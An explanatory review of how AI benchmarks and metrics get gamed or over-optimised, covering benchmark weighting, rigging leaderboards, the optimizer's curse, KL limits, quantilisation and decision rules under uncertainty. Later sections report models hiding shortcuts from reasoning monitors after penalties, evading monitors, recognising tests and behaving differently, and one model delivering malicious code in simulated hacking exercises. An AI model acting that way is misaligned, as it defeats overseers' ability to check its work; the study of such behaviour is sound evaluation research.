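For a single item with improvability x and noise s, the best weight is

v* = xw / (x + rs).

Suppose w = 1 and rs = 1. An item that developers can improve easily, with x = 4, gets a weight of 0.8, and one that is hard to improve, with x = 0.25, gets 0.2. The fraction has the same form as the shrinkage formula for noisy estimates, but noise matters here for a different reason. A developer that dislikes risk won't work hard to raise a score that depends on luck. If the developer didn't mind risk, r would be zero and the weight would equal w however hard the item was to improve.

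We can also use the formula to find the value of measuring a neglected task. We keep the same two tasks, with a perfect coding test, and vary the noise in a test of reliability. Leaving a task unmeasured is equivalent to measuring it with infinite noise.

| Noise in the reliability test (rσ²) | Best weight on coding | Best weight on reliability | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.17 |
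| 1 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| No test | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 |

Even the noisiest of these tests makes the net gain about six times as large as it is with no test. It also raises the best weight on coding from 0.25 to 0.40, because the developer now loses something by neglecting reliability. An evaluator who worries that a capability benchmark has too much influence may do better to add a rough measure of what it leaves out than to keep lowering the benchmark's weight.

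### An audit of existing test items

Haupt and colleagues used their three quantities to audit OLMES, a standard collection of benchmarks that includes MMLU. They based the social values on a survey of 1,500 workers, who said how much they wanted AI to automate tasks in their jobs and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. A language model matched each test item to the five kinds of work activity the item drew on most. This gave each item one score for how much workers wanted AI to automate those activities and another for how much they wanted AI to help people with them.

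An item is on the frontier if no other item does better on one of these scores without doing worse on the other. Of the 317 items compared, eight were on the frontier, all from general-knowledge benchmarks. None of the 52 maths items was on it. The maths items mostly drew on activities such as processing information, for which workers wanted less help from AI.

This is weak evidence for dropping maths items. The audit scores an item by the work it resembles, but practice at maths may also improve a model's reasoning in other areas. That benefit would appear in the formula as part of M, which the comparison of worker preferences leaves out. Haupt and colleagues also acknowledge that worker preferences omit consumers, students and safety. A different survey could produce a different frontier.

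To estimate improvability, they used a family of models with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) that had received different amounts of each kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example questions and answers, was the most efficient way to raise scores on 50.3% of the items. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, was most efficient for 35.4%, and pretraining on more text for 14.3%. Items that responded best to pretraining typically took 29 times as many resources to improve as those that responded best to fine-tuning. Under equal weights, a developer would therefore put most of its effort into items that it can improve by fine-tuning.

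The estimates for single items are very rough. One question about dog tricks ranked 1,489th for ease of improvement, with a 95% interval from 194th to 13,373rd. The pretraining estimates rest on only three versions of the model. The noise figures come from even smaller, 410-million-parameter models, trained repeatedly with different random starting points. Leading models are far larger, and nobody knows whether the estimates would be higher or lower for them.

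Haupt and colleagues did not calculate v*, which would have required choosing a value for r. Their formula assumes that the benchmark score is a weighted sum, so it can't represent a rule that one bad failure disqualifies a system. Their main model has a single developer, but they show that the formula keeps its form when two developers compete.

A more serious problem is that the formula treats every rise in an item's score as a real improvement. It therefore gives more weight to items that are easy to raise, whereas Björkegren and colleagues give less weight to behaviour that is easy to change. The formula is right if the easy method makes the system better, because society then wants developers to use it. If the method only changes the score, Björkegren and colleagues are right, because rewarding it wastes money and hides how good the system really is.

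Fine-tuning can do either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice with multiple choice can raise an MMLU score without adding knowledge. An evaluator could check for this by testing the same knowledge in another format. If only 3 points of a 10-point gain remained in that format, each point of the original score would be worth 0.3 of what it seemed. In the one-item example with x = 4, the best weight would fall from 0.8 to 0.24.

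### Making a metric harder to game

An evaluator can also change how a metric works so that developers gain less from working on the score alone. Manheim suggests starting with "pre-gaming", in which the people who design a metric imagine how they would cheat it. This takes little effort and may show which faults matter. Manheim warns against fixing every fault with a rule about methods, because such rules can stop people from finding better ways to reach the goal.

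A common next step is to add different measures, but this doesn't help if they all fail in the same way. For example, giving a school more tests won't make its results more reliable if it can cheat on all of them.

The way an evaluator combines the measures also affects how easily a developer can raise the score. Suppose a model scores 5 points below its only rival on each of ten tasks. If its developer trains it on the answers to one task and its score there rises by 50 points, the two models will have the same average. If the evaluator instead counts the tasks each model wins, the developer has to train it on the answers to five tasks to tie.

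Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) measured this difference on real leaderboards in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*. For each model on a leaderboard, they calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include in training to bring that model to the top. The mean win rate is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over the tasks.

| Leaderboard | Median number of tasks needed, simple average | Median number needed, mean win rate |
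|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | 13 | 22 |
| MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | 16 | 44.5 |

The median covers every model on each list, including weak ones, so a developer whose model is already near the top would presumably need fewer tasks. Gordienko and colleagues also assume that training on one task leaves the scores on all the others unchanged and that no rival does the same thing. They prove that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is a problem with no known method that is fast in every case. This gives little protection in practice, because a developer can use any set that works, even if another would take less effort.

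Win rates discard the size of each lead, so a model that is slightly better on most tasks can beat one that is far better on the rest. An evaluator who cares about large differences loses some information by using win rates, but the ranking is harder to rig.

### Secrecy, chance and late choices

Developers can't train for a test they haven't seen, so many benchmarks keep some or all of their questions private. Manheim thinks secrecy works when people understand the goal and can't easily guess how the evaluator will measure it. Secrecy becomes less effective as people see who gets rewarded, and it gives insiders something to leak. Secret metrics are therefore best used once and then replaced, like exam papers. Björkegren and colleagues simulated the common practice of keeping a formula secret and updating it as people learn to game it. They found that this process could take many rounds to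 settle or never settle.

A secret test can also measure the wrong mix of abilities. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six developers, 13 benchmarks, and customers with different needs. Language models played the developers, the funders and the regulator. The researchers compared each benchmark's published scores with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs it matched best. When all the benchmarks became private, the gap between score and satisfaction narrowed on ten of them and widened on three.

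One of the three, a test of clinical reasoning, was supposed to depend mostly on knowledge. Its private version gave less credit for knowledge and more for reasoning. The simulated developers were stronger at reasoning because the other benchmarks rewarded it, so scores rose, but customers were no happier. When the private questions had the same mixture as the public ones, no benchmark showed a consistent change.

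The simulation can't show how often this happens, because Dave and colleagues chose how the private tests differed from the public ones. In runs with simple rule-based developers, the changed scoring accounted for 93% to 96% of the shift, and changes in what the developers worked on accounted for very little. So the result is better evidence about the effect of badly matched private tests than about whether secrecy deters gaming. An evaluator can guard against the mismatch by checking that the private questions cover the same content as the goal.

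Another defence is to make part of the choice random, for example by announcing ten metrics and drawing the one that will count. Manheim expects this to make gaming less rewarding but also to seem unfair. In the linear models above, however, a developer that doesn't mind risk responds only to each metric's average weight, so drawing one metric out of ten gives it the same incentives as averaging all ten.

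Auditing a random sample still saves money. If an expert audit costs too much to run on every system, the evaluator could audit a random tenth of systems and give each result ten times the weight. Developers would have the same reason to prepare as if every system were audited, though a developer that dislikes risk would prefer a smaller, more certain reward.

The evaluator can also choose the criteria after the developers have finished their work. The evaluator can then spot and ignore a gamed metric, but can also choose criteria that justify a decision already made. Manheim suggests publishing the full list of metrics beforehand and allowing only limited changes later, such as dropping a metric or lowering its weight. An uninvolved third party could make those changes. Developers would then know that they might gain nothing from gaming a metric, but they would have to wait longer to learn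 which metrics counted.

### Rules for companies that want to comply cheaply

A regulator has less freedom than a leaderboard's operator to keep its criteria secret or change them later, and a company can choose to stay out of the market. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a rule can keep out every company that fails a requirement and still attract every company that meets it. In their model, the regulator charges an entry fee and offers licences that tie how much a company can earn to its system's test results. The regulator wants a company to expect to earn more than the fee if it meets the requirement and less if it doesn't.

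Suppose the rule requires at least 70% accuracy for each of two groups of patients. One model gets 90% for the first group and 60% for the second, and another gets 60% and 90%. Both fail. A company that sends each case to one of the two models at random gets 75% for each group and passes.

If a licence loses money on average for each of the two models, it also loses money for the mixture, because the mixture's expected earnings are the average of theirs. An honest company with a single model that gets 75% for both groups would produce the same test results as the mixture, so it would lose money too. The regulator therefore has to let in some companies that fail or turn away some that pass.

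Singh and colleagues prove that a perfect set of licences exists if and only if the set of failing results is closed and convex. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, and convex means that every random mixture of failing systems also fails. A minimum for overall accuracy meets this condition. A checklist with a separate minimum for each criterion usually doesn't, even if each minimum could be enforced alone. A cautious regulator can treat every mixture of failing systems as a failure, which excludes all bad systems but also some good ones.

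The theorem assumes that companies know how good their systems are and act only on expected profit, and that the regulator sees only how the systems behave on tests. A regulator that could inspect a company's software might notice that it was switching between two failing models. So when a rule has several separate minimums, the theorem is a reason to ask for more than test results, not a reason to merge the minimums into one average.

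Companies may also do what a rule visibly requires and little else. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, call this proxy compliance. In their model, a company sells an AI system to a customer, who can monitor the system for harm. The company decides how open to be to inspection and how much to spend on preventing harm. The company can sell the system only if it meets a minimum level of openness, and pays a penalty if harm occurs and somebody can prove it.

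The company meets only the minimum level of openness, because any more would cost money and make a penalty more likely. It then spends on prevention until another dollar would reduce expected penalties by less than a dollar. If customers can't easily switch to another supplier, they gain little from finding faults, so they monitor less and the company spends less on prevention. Manheim describes a related effect in aviation, where a limit on crews' working hours led airlines to schedule their crews close to the limit.

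Burnat and Davidson give an example in which the system has a 60% chance of causing harm if the company does nothing, and society would want the company to remove all of that risk. With high switching costs, the company removes 23 percentage points of the risk. With low switching costs, it removes 33 points. With both low switching costs and strong independent audits, it removes all 60.

The audits alone account for the result in that last case. By Burnat and Davidson's formula, audits less than half as strong would have removed the whole risk even with high switching costs. Incident reports that reach the regulator, and liability for harm whether or not the company was open to inspection, also increase prevention in the model, and neither depends on evidence that the company controls.

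The numbers are invented, and the model has one company, one period and a risk that everyone knows in advance. It also assumes that auditors are independent, while Burnat and Davidson warn that auditors and the companies they inspect can share an interest in looking rigorous. A higher minimum for openness would also help. In the example, raising it from 0.2 to about 0.92, on a scale from 0 to 1, would make the company remove all the risk without any independent audit. But that works only if openness produces evidence that others can use against the company. If the company can meet the requirement with documents it writes itself, a higher minimum may lead to longer documents without reducing the risk.

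## Deciding how hard to select or train on a metric

A metric can mislead a team that pushes too hard for high scores, even if nobody games it. A benchmark that is a good guide for choosing between two models may be a poor one for choosing among a thousand, or for repeatedly training a model to raise its score. Optimisation pressure is the strength of that selection or training. A team has to decide how much pressure to apply as well as how much weight to give the metric, because a weight that is right at low pressure can be badly wrong at high pressure.

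### Picking the best of many candidates

The simplest way to optimize for a metric is to produce several candidates and keep the one with the highest score. The candidates could be versions of a model, prompts, or answers to the same question. Suppose the score and the goal both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.6. If we measure each in standard deviations above its average, a candidate's expected value on the goal is 0.6 times its score.

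The best of 10 candidates scores 1.54 on average, so we should expect it to achieve 0.92 on the goal. The best of 100 scores 2.51, for an expected 1.50 on the goal, and the best of 1,000 scores 3.24, for an expected 1.94. Each tenfold increase in candidates brings a smaller gain, but the expected value on the goal keeps rising. The gap between the winner's score and its expected value on the goal also grows, from 0.62 with 10 candidates to 1.30 with 1,000, so a team that takes scores at face value will overestimate the winner by more as it tries more candidates.

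*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this disappointment. It is a case of regressional Goodhart, since the highest estimate is usually high partly by luck. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average 0.85.

The disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. When their true values are 1 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are 3 apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. These numbers come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), whose original simulation overstated how quickly the disappointment shrinks.

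In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the choice may be sound even though the forecast of its value is too optimistic. The curse therefore matters more for certifying a system than for comparing it with others. Shrinkage corrects the forecast. It can also change the choice if some estimates are noisier than others, because a very high score from a small test may deserve to rank below a fairly high score from a large one.

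*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured the curse on public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, two of the 173 models tied for the lead at 79.2%. To estimate how much of that score was luck, the researchers drew 268 tasks at random, with repeats, from the benchmark's 500 and ranked all the models on that sample. They recorded how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark, averaged this gap over 5,000 samples, and scaled the average down because the full benchmark is larger. The estimated excess was 0.9 points, so the leaders' corrected score was 78.3%.

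That matters because the top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

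They also put 13 models in the leading group on SWE-bench Verified, because the test could not reliably separate them. A buyer could reasonably choose among those 13 on price, although some may well be worse than others. The correction accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for the much larger gap METR found between passing the tests and satisfying maintainers.

A team that tries many prompts on a benchmark and reports the best result has the same problem. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the team first fix a shortlist of prompts, then make many different two-way splits of a fresh set of questions. In each split, one part determines how much weight each prompt gets, and the other measures how well the weighted choice performs. In experiments with 11 open models, the method sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned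 prompt was better than the default.

### When errors are rare but large

The reassuring result for 1,000 candidates depends on the errors following a bell curve. Suppose instead that the score is exactly right for 99% of candidates, too high by 13.3 standard deviations of the goal for 0.5%, and too low by the same amount for the other 0.5%. The candidates with inflated scores might be passing the tests without doing the task. The correlation between score and goal is still 0.6.

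| Candidates tried | Winner's expected goal value, bell-curve errors | Winner's expected goal value, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.57 |
| 1,000 | 1.94 | 1.10 |

With 10 candidates, there is a 95% chance that none has an inflated score, and the metric works very well, but with 1,000, about five have inflated scores, and one of them almost always gets the top score. A team that tested the metric only in small searches would have had good reason to trust it.

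In this example, a score of 14 would stand out, and an evaluator who knew about the fault could subtract 13.3. *Embedded Agency* describes a similar case, in which every score is 10 too high or 10 too low and Bayesian reasoning removes almost all of the error. But it also points out that the calculation is often too hard to do, and that it works only if the evaluator's assumptions allow for the kind of error that occurs. An evaluator who had never thought of the fault would not know to subtract anything.

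The inflated scores here are all wrong by the same amount, so a search through 10,000 candidates would do better again, because it would find the best of about 50 inflated candidates. Errors with a thick tail are worse. Extreme errors are then rare but far more common than under a bell curve, so a longer search keeps finding larger ones.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang analysed several shapes of error, assuming the error is independent of the goal. When both follow bell curves, the correlation among the top scorers falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. When the goal has a maximum and the errors have a somewhat thicker, exponential tail, the goal stops improving beyond a certain score but doesn't get worse. When the errors follow a power law, which has a thicker tail still, the goal improves at first and then falls back to what a random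 choice would give. They show this last result for a metric whose overall correlation with the goal is about 0.99999.

This is because the goal can add only a limited amount to the score, while the error can add any amount. Among candidates with extreme scores, nearly all of the score is error, so it gives almost no information about the goal. If the goal has the thicker tail instead, harder selection makes the score a better guide, because an extreme score probably belongs to an exceptional system.

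El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on selection when errors have thick tails. If the correlation is ρ, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction than

√(1/ρ² − 1).

Under the formula, a correlation of 0.9 means keeping at least the top 48% or so, and a correlation of 0.99 means keeping at least the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This limit is probably too strict as a general rule. In one of the paper's own examples, where the goal also had a fairly thick tail, the formula gave a limit of about 1 in 256, but the harm appeared only when selecting about 1 in 4 million.

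In practice, nobody has enough data to know the shape of the tail, but a team can measure the goal directly for a few of the highest-scoring candidates and a few just below them. If the goal no longer rises with the score, selecting harder is not worth the risk.

The thickness of the tail isn't the whole story, either. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They call the effect benign if the score becomes less informative among the top scorers but the goal still approaches its maximum. It is weak if the goal stays below some level short of the maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. (The 2024 paper used "strong" for a negative correlation among the top scorers.)

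They find that with bell curves, the effect remains benign even when the goal and the error are related, as long as the goal varies more. They also construct a case in which the worst systems tend to get the largest errors. There, doubling the score required for selection cuts the expected goal to a quarter. A thinner tail makes this worse, cutting it to an eighth. An evaluator therefore needs to ask which systems the metric overrates, as well as how large the errors can be.

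El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system that changes its users' tastes. The designers' test assumed that users hold on to their own tastes ten times as firmly as they really do. Across 100,000 versions of the system, test scores correlated at 0.8 with true user satisfaction. The best version had a true satisfaction of 56,539, but the version with the highest test score had only 986. The example is artificial, and its satisfaction formula rewards near-perfect matches so heavily that extreme results are likely. Still, when users adapt to a system, comparing more versions on a fixed test can lead to a worse choice.

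### Goals that the metric leaves out

So far we have considered metrics that measure the goal with some error. Many metrics also leave out part of the goal, which is why Holmstrom and Milgrom's developer neglected reliability to work on coding. In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved how far such neglect goes when optimisation continues to the end. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth restates their theorem and argues that it supports a narrower conclusion than they drew.

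In their model, the state of the world consists of several features, such as a system's speed, accuracy and honesty. Each feature has a minimum, and increasing any feature uses limited resources. The proxy rises with each feature it includes and does not depend on the rest. They prove that if optimisation settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every omitted feature is at its minimum.

The proxy is at its highest only when every feature it omits is at its minimum. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy. Using those resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes would then raise the proxy.

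Neth's example has two features, x and y, which are both at least 0. The true goal is x + y, and the limit on resources is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best possible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Suppose the proxy is x alone and both features start at 3. The table shows one path that optimisation could take.

| x (the proxy) | y (omitted) | x + y (the true goal) |
|---|---|---|
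| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first there are spare resources, so x can rise without lowering y. After that, each gain in x lowers y by a larger amount, and the last quarter-point gain in x lowers y by 2 points. At the end, the proxy is at its highest and the goal is well below where it started.

The theorem guarantees only that y ends up at its minimum, so a further argument is needed to show that this is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a mathematical condition called compactness, under which maximising the proxy can do any amount of harm, provided that some omitted feature can fall low enough. Neth's first objection is that features may not be able to fall that low. In the example, a developer who started with both features at 2 would finish with 4.25, slightly better than the original 4. The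 second objection is that the condition excludes any goal for which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can fail for such goals too.

Neth offers two conditions instead. Minimal Balance holds when every state that is best for the true goal has at least one feature that the proxy omits above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't reach the best state. Actual Balance holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and any possible state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves us worse off than doing nothing. The example meets Minimal Balance from either starting point, but meets Actual Balance only when both features start at 3.

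Before training hard on a metric, a team can use Actual Balance to ask whether the metric omits anything whose complete loss would outweigh any possible gain. For a medical system judged on diagnostic accuracy, that might be its tendency to admit uncertainty. Neth also defines a loss that quantifies the value of better measurement. In the example, maximising the proxy gives 2.39 less than the best possible state, so it would be worth giving up as much as 2.39 to pursue the true goal directly.

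These results apply in the long run and don't show how much training is too much. They also assume that increasing one feature always leaves fewer resources for the others. In AI development, a better training method can make a model both more accurate and more reliable, and reducing reliability may then free no resources for improving accuracy. The theorem is more relevant once a developer has exhausted such improvements and has to trade one feature for another.

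### When to stop training

If performance on the goal rises and then falls as training continues, the obvious remedy is to stop near the peak. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this rise and fall in small simulated worlds, such as grids in which an agent looks for an exit. They gave each world a true reward and a series of proxies that resembled it to varying degrees, then optimised the agent for each proxy at increasing levels of pressure. The true reward dropped from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. That percentage depends on the worlds and proxies they sampled, so it isn't an estimate for language models.

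They explain the fall geometrically. Each way of behaving is a point in space, and each reward is a direction. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, following the proxy raises both rewards at first. But the limits on what the agent can do act like walls. When training reaches a wall, it continues along it in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lead away from the true goal.

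Their stopping rule requires the user to supply θ, the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward. If training moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the proxy rises at cos φ times its fastest possible rate. The true reward could lie another θ degrees away, so it may be falling once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which happens when cos φ is less than sin θ. The rule therefore stops training when the proxy's gain for a given change in behaviour falls below sin θ times the fastest possible rate. If θ is 30 degrees, training stops when the gain has halved, and if θ is 53 degrees, it stops when the gain has fallen by only a fifth.

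The rule kept the true reward from falling in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. It loses this much because it stops as soon as any plausible true reward might fall, even though most would still be rising. If the user sets θ too low, it can fail to prevent a fall. The rule therefore suits cases where overshooting would do much more harm than stopping too soon.

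Neth discusses a looser version in which developers watch the goal itself and stop when it seems to be getting worse. They only need to tell which way the goal is moving, not measure it exactly. This can still be hard if the harm appears months later or something else is changing at the same time. After stopping, they can look for a better proxy and start again.

### Staying close to a trusted baseline

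Another approach is to limit how far training can move a model from a version that people already trust. Developers usually measure the distance by KL divergence, which is zero if the two versions give every answer with the same probability and grows as the probabilities separate. The unit is the nat. Choosing the best of n answers moves the distribution by about

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.4 nats for the best of 10 and 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000.

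Working with models of the GPT-3 generation, OpenAI could typically train to about 10 nats on tasks such as summarising before the true objective began to fall. To get that far by picking the best answer instead, it would have had to sample about 60,000 answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found in 2022 that the true objective again rose and then fell, but fell more gently when the reward model was larger or had more training data. It used another reward model to represent the true goal, so its measure of the goal was also a proxy. The 10-nat limit describes old models and reward models, and developers have to find the turning point again for new ones.

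A distance limit also gives little protection against errors with thick tails, as Majka and El-Mhamdi note from earlier work. Suppose the trusted model gives a certain answer one time in a million, and the reward model overrates that answer by 1,000 points. Training that raises the answer's frequency to one in 100 moves the model only about 0.08 nats from the trusted one, less than picking the better of two answers. It also raises the average score by about 10 points without bringing the model closer to the goal.

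Quantilisation avoids this weakness by limiting how much more likely any answer can become. The system picks at random from the top-scoring fraction f of a trusted distribution, rather than always taking the highest-scoring answer. If f is 1%, no answer can become more than 100 times as likely as it was in that distribution. The one-in-a-million answer would appear at most once in 10,000 draws and add only about 0.1 points to the average score.

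*Embedded Agency* gives a bound on the error. If the metric overrates options from the trusted distribution by c on average, it overrates an option drawn at random from the top fraction f by at most c/f on average. The error reaches this bound when all of the overrating falls within that fraction. A team that can accept an average error of r should therefore set f to at least c/r.

The earlier example of rare, large errors shows why f matters. With very many candidates, a random pick from the top 10% has an expected goal value of 1.69, which rises to 1.94 for the top 3%. In the top 1%, half the candidates have inflated scores, and the expected value is only 1.44. In the top 0.5%, all the scores are inflated, and the expected value is zero. The average overrating is 0.067, so the formula gives a bound of 2.2 for the top 3%, which is exactly how much the metric overrates candidates in that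 group on average.

But a team rarely knows c. It also needs a trusted distribution, which may not exist for a new kind of system, and the top fraction of a poor distribution is still poor. Lowering f often improves results for a while, which tempts developers to keep lowering it until performance suddenly collapses. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilising system has no particular reason to make any new system it builds quantilise too.

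Developers can also train several reward models and lower an answer's score when the models disagree about it. Disagreement is a useful sign that the answer is unlike those the models were trained on. This method doesn't catch mistakes that all the models share, and as Neth points out, a whole set of proxies can leave out the same feature.

### Keeping a metric out of training

Sometimes it is best not to train on a metric at all, because it is more useful for monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

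Part of the improvement came from the model mentioning its shortcuts less often, so counting only open mentions would have made the penalty look like a great success. By reducing these mentions, the training also damaged the evidence that developers would have used to check the model. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had already reported the same pattern. Penalising a model for stating bad intentions did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught the model to hide its intent.

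Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This rule protects the metric from one kind of pressure but doesn't make it fully reliable. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the released model's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often get past a monitor when it has a reason to, with some loss of performance on hard tasks.

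## Deciding when the link between metric and goal is uncertain

Reducing the noise in a score may not resolve doubt about what the score means for the goal. A developer who reads ten times as much of a model's written reasoning gets a more precise count of the shortcuts that appear in it, but still can't tell how many the model took without writing them down.

### Doubt that more test items won't reduce

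Economists call this second kind of doubt an identification problem. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes these problems as the difficulties that remain however large the sample gets, and thinks they are often the larger obstacle.

For example, suppose 60% of an AI assistant's users answer a survey, and 80% of those respondents say the assistant solved their problem. That is 48% of all users. The share of all users who would say the same is between 48%, if none of the nonrespondents would, and 88%, if all of them would. A survey ten times as large with the same response rate would leave the range just as wide.

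Dominitz and Manski (2025) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that only a different kind of data or an assumption can narrow such a range. The data might be records of which non-respondents came back with the same problem. The assumption might be that satisfaction among non-respondents is within 10 points of the respondents' 80%, which narrows the range to between 76% and 84%. Assuming that the two groups are equally satisfied gives exactly 80%. Stronger assumptions bring stronger but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility".

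An ordinary confidence interval accounts only for noise. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues warn in *proxymate* that a valid interval for a proxy can be wrong for the outcome it stands for, because the proxy may be biased in ways that are hard to predict. A simple way to allow for this bias, used in *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025), is to assume that the measured effect differs from the true one by at most some amount k.

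Suppose one model leads another by 5 points on a benchmark, with a standard error of 2 points, so the 95% interval is about 1 to 9. If the lead may also be up to 4 points above or below the real difference, the interval widens to between −3 and 13. Quadrupling the number of questions would narrow it only to between −1 and 11, and no number of questions would make it narrower than 1 to 9.

### Models that recognise a test

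Past cases provide useful evidence about k only if the new system's score is related to the goal in the same way as the scores in those cases. That relation can change if the new system can tell when someone is testing it.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model questions about them, such as whether anyone would suffer from a slightly wrong answer. Given one transcript of each kind, the models could pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

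These figures describe how well models can recognise a test when asked, but a model may not consider the question unprompted. The figures also depend on which model produced the real-use transcripts, which accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcripts seemed, enough to change the models' ranking. Li and colleagues recommend reporting test results together with how easily models recognise the test, since a recognisable test may not show how a model behaves elsewhere.

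In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (October 2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60% of simulated hacking exercises, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. They could not confidently attribute the lower rates to better alignment, because the newer models recognised the tests far more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right. Running the same exercises more often would not resolve that disagreement.

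A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, recommends that developers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

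The direction of any effect is uncertain too. A model may behave well because it thinks people are watching, or badly because it thinks a simulation has no consequences. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to adjust their confidence.

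More realistic tests are one remedy. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios that the tested models could not reliably distinguish from real use, though later models may be able to.

A safety test can become much less reliable when systems recognise it. Suppose a test caught 90% of unsafe systems in past trials, when none of them could recognise it. If five in nine new unsafe systems recognise the test and behave well until it ends, it will catch only 40% of the new ones. The evaluator can't tell from past trials which rate applies now.

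### Three decision rules on one example

Suppose one candidate system in ten is unsafe, releasing an unsafe system does 30 times as much harm as the benefit B of releasing a safe one, and the test passes 95% of safe systems. If the test catches a share c of unsafe systems and the evaluator releases every system that passes, the average gain per candidate is

0.9 × 0.95 × B − 0.1 × (1 − c) × 30B = (3c − 2.145)B.

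Releasing produces a gain of 0.255B if the catch rate is 80%. If the rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, the result ranges from a loss of 0.945B to a gain of 0.555B. Releasing breaks even at a catch rate of 71.5%, while holding everything back always produces zero.

Dominitz and Manski describe a first step that almost everyone accepts: discard any option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Releasing every candidate without a test would lose 2.1B at any catch rate, so the evaluator can rule it out. The evaluator can then either release the systems that pass or hold everything back. Each option is better at some catch rates, and there is no single best way to choose between them.

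The expected-value rule weights each possible result by its probability. If catch rates of 40% and 90% are equally likely, the mean catch rate is 65% and releasing loses 0.195B on average, so the evaluator does not release.

The worst-case rule, also called maximin, picks the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst result is −0.945B for releasing and zero for holding back, so the evaluator again holds back.

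Minimax regret also uses the worst case, but it compares each option with the best choice the evaluator could have made. Releasing has a regret of 0.945B if the catch rate is 40%. Holding back has a regret of 0.555B if the rate is 90%, because the evaluator has missed the gain from releasing. Holding back has the smaller worst regret, so all three rules lead to the same decision.

Small changes to the evaluator's beliefs are enough to separate them.

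| Possible catch rates | Expected value | Worst case | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% or 90%, equally likely | Hold back (releasing brings −0.195B) | Hold back | Hold back |
| 60% or 90%, equally likely | Release (+0.105B) | Hold back | Release |
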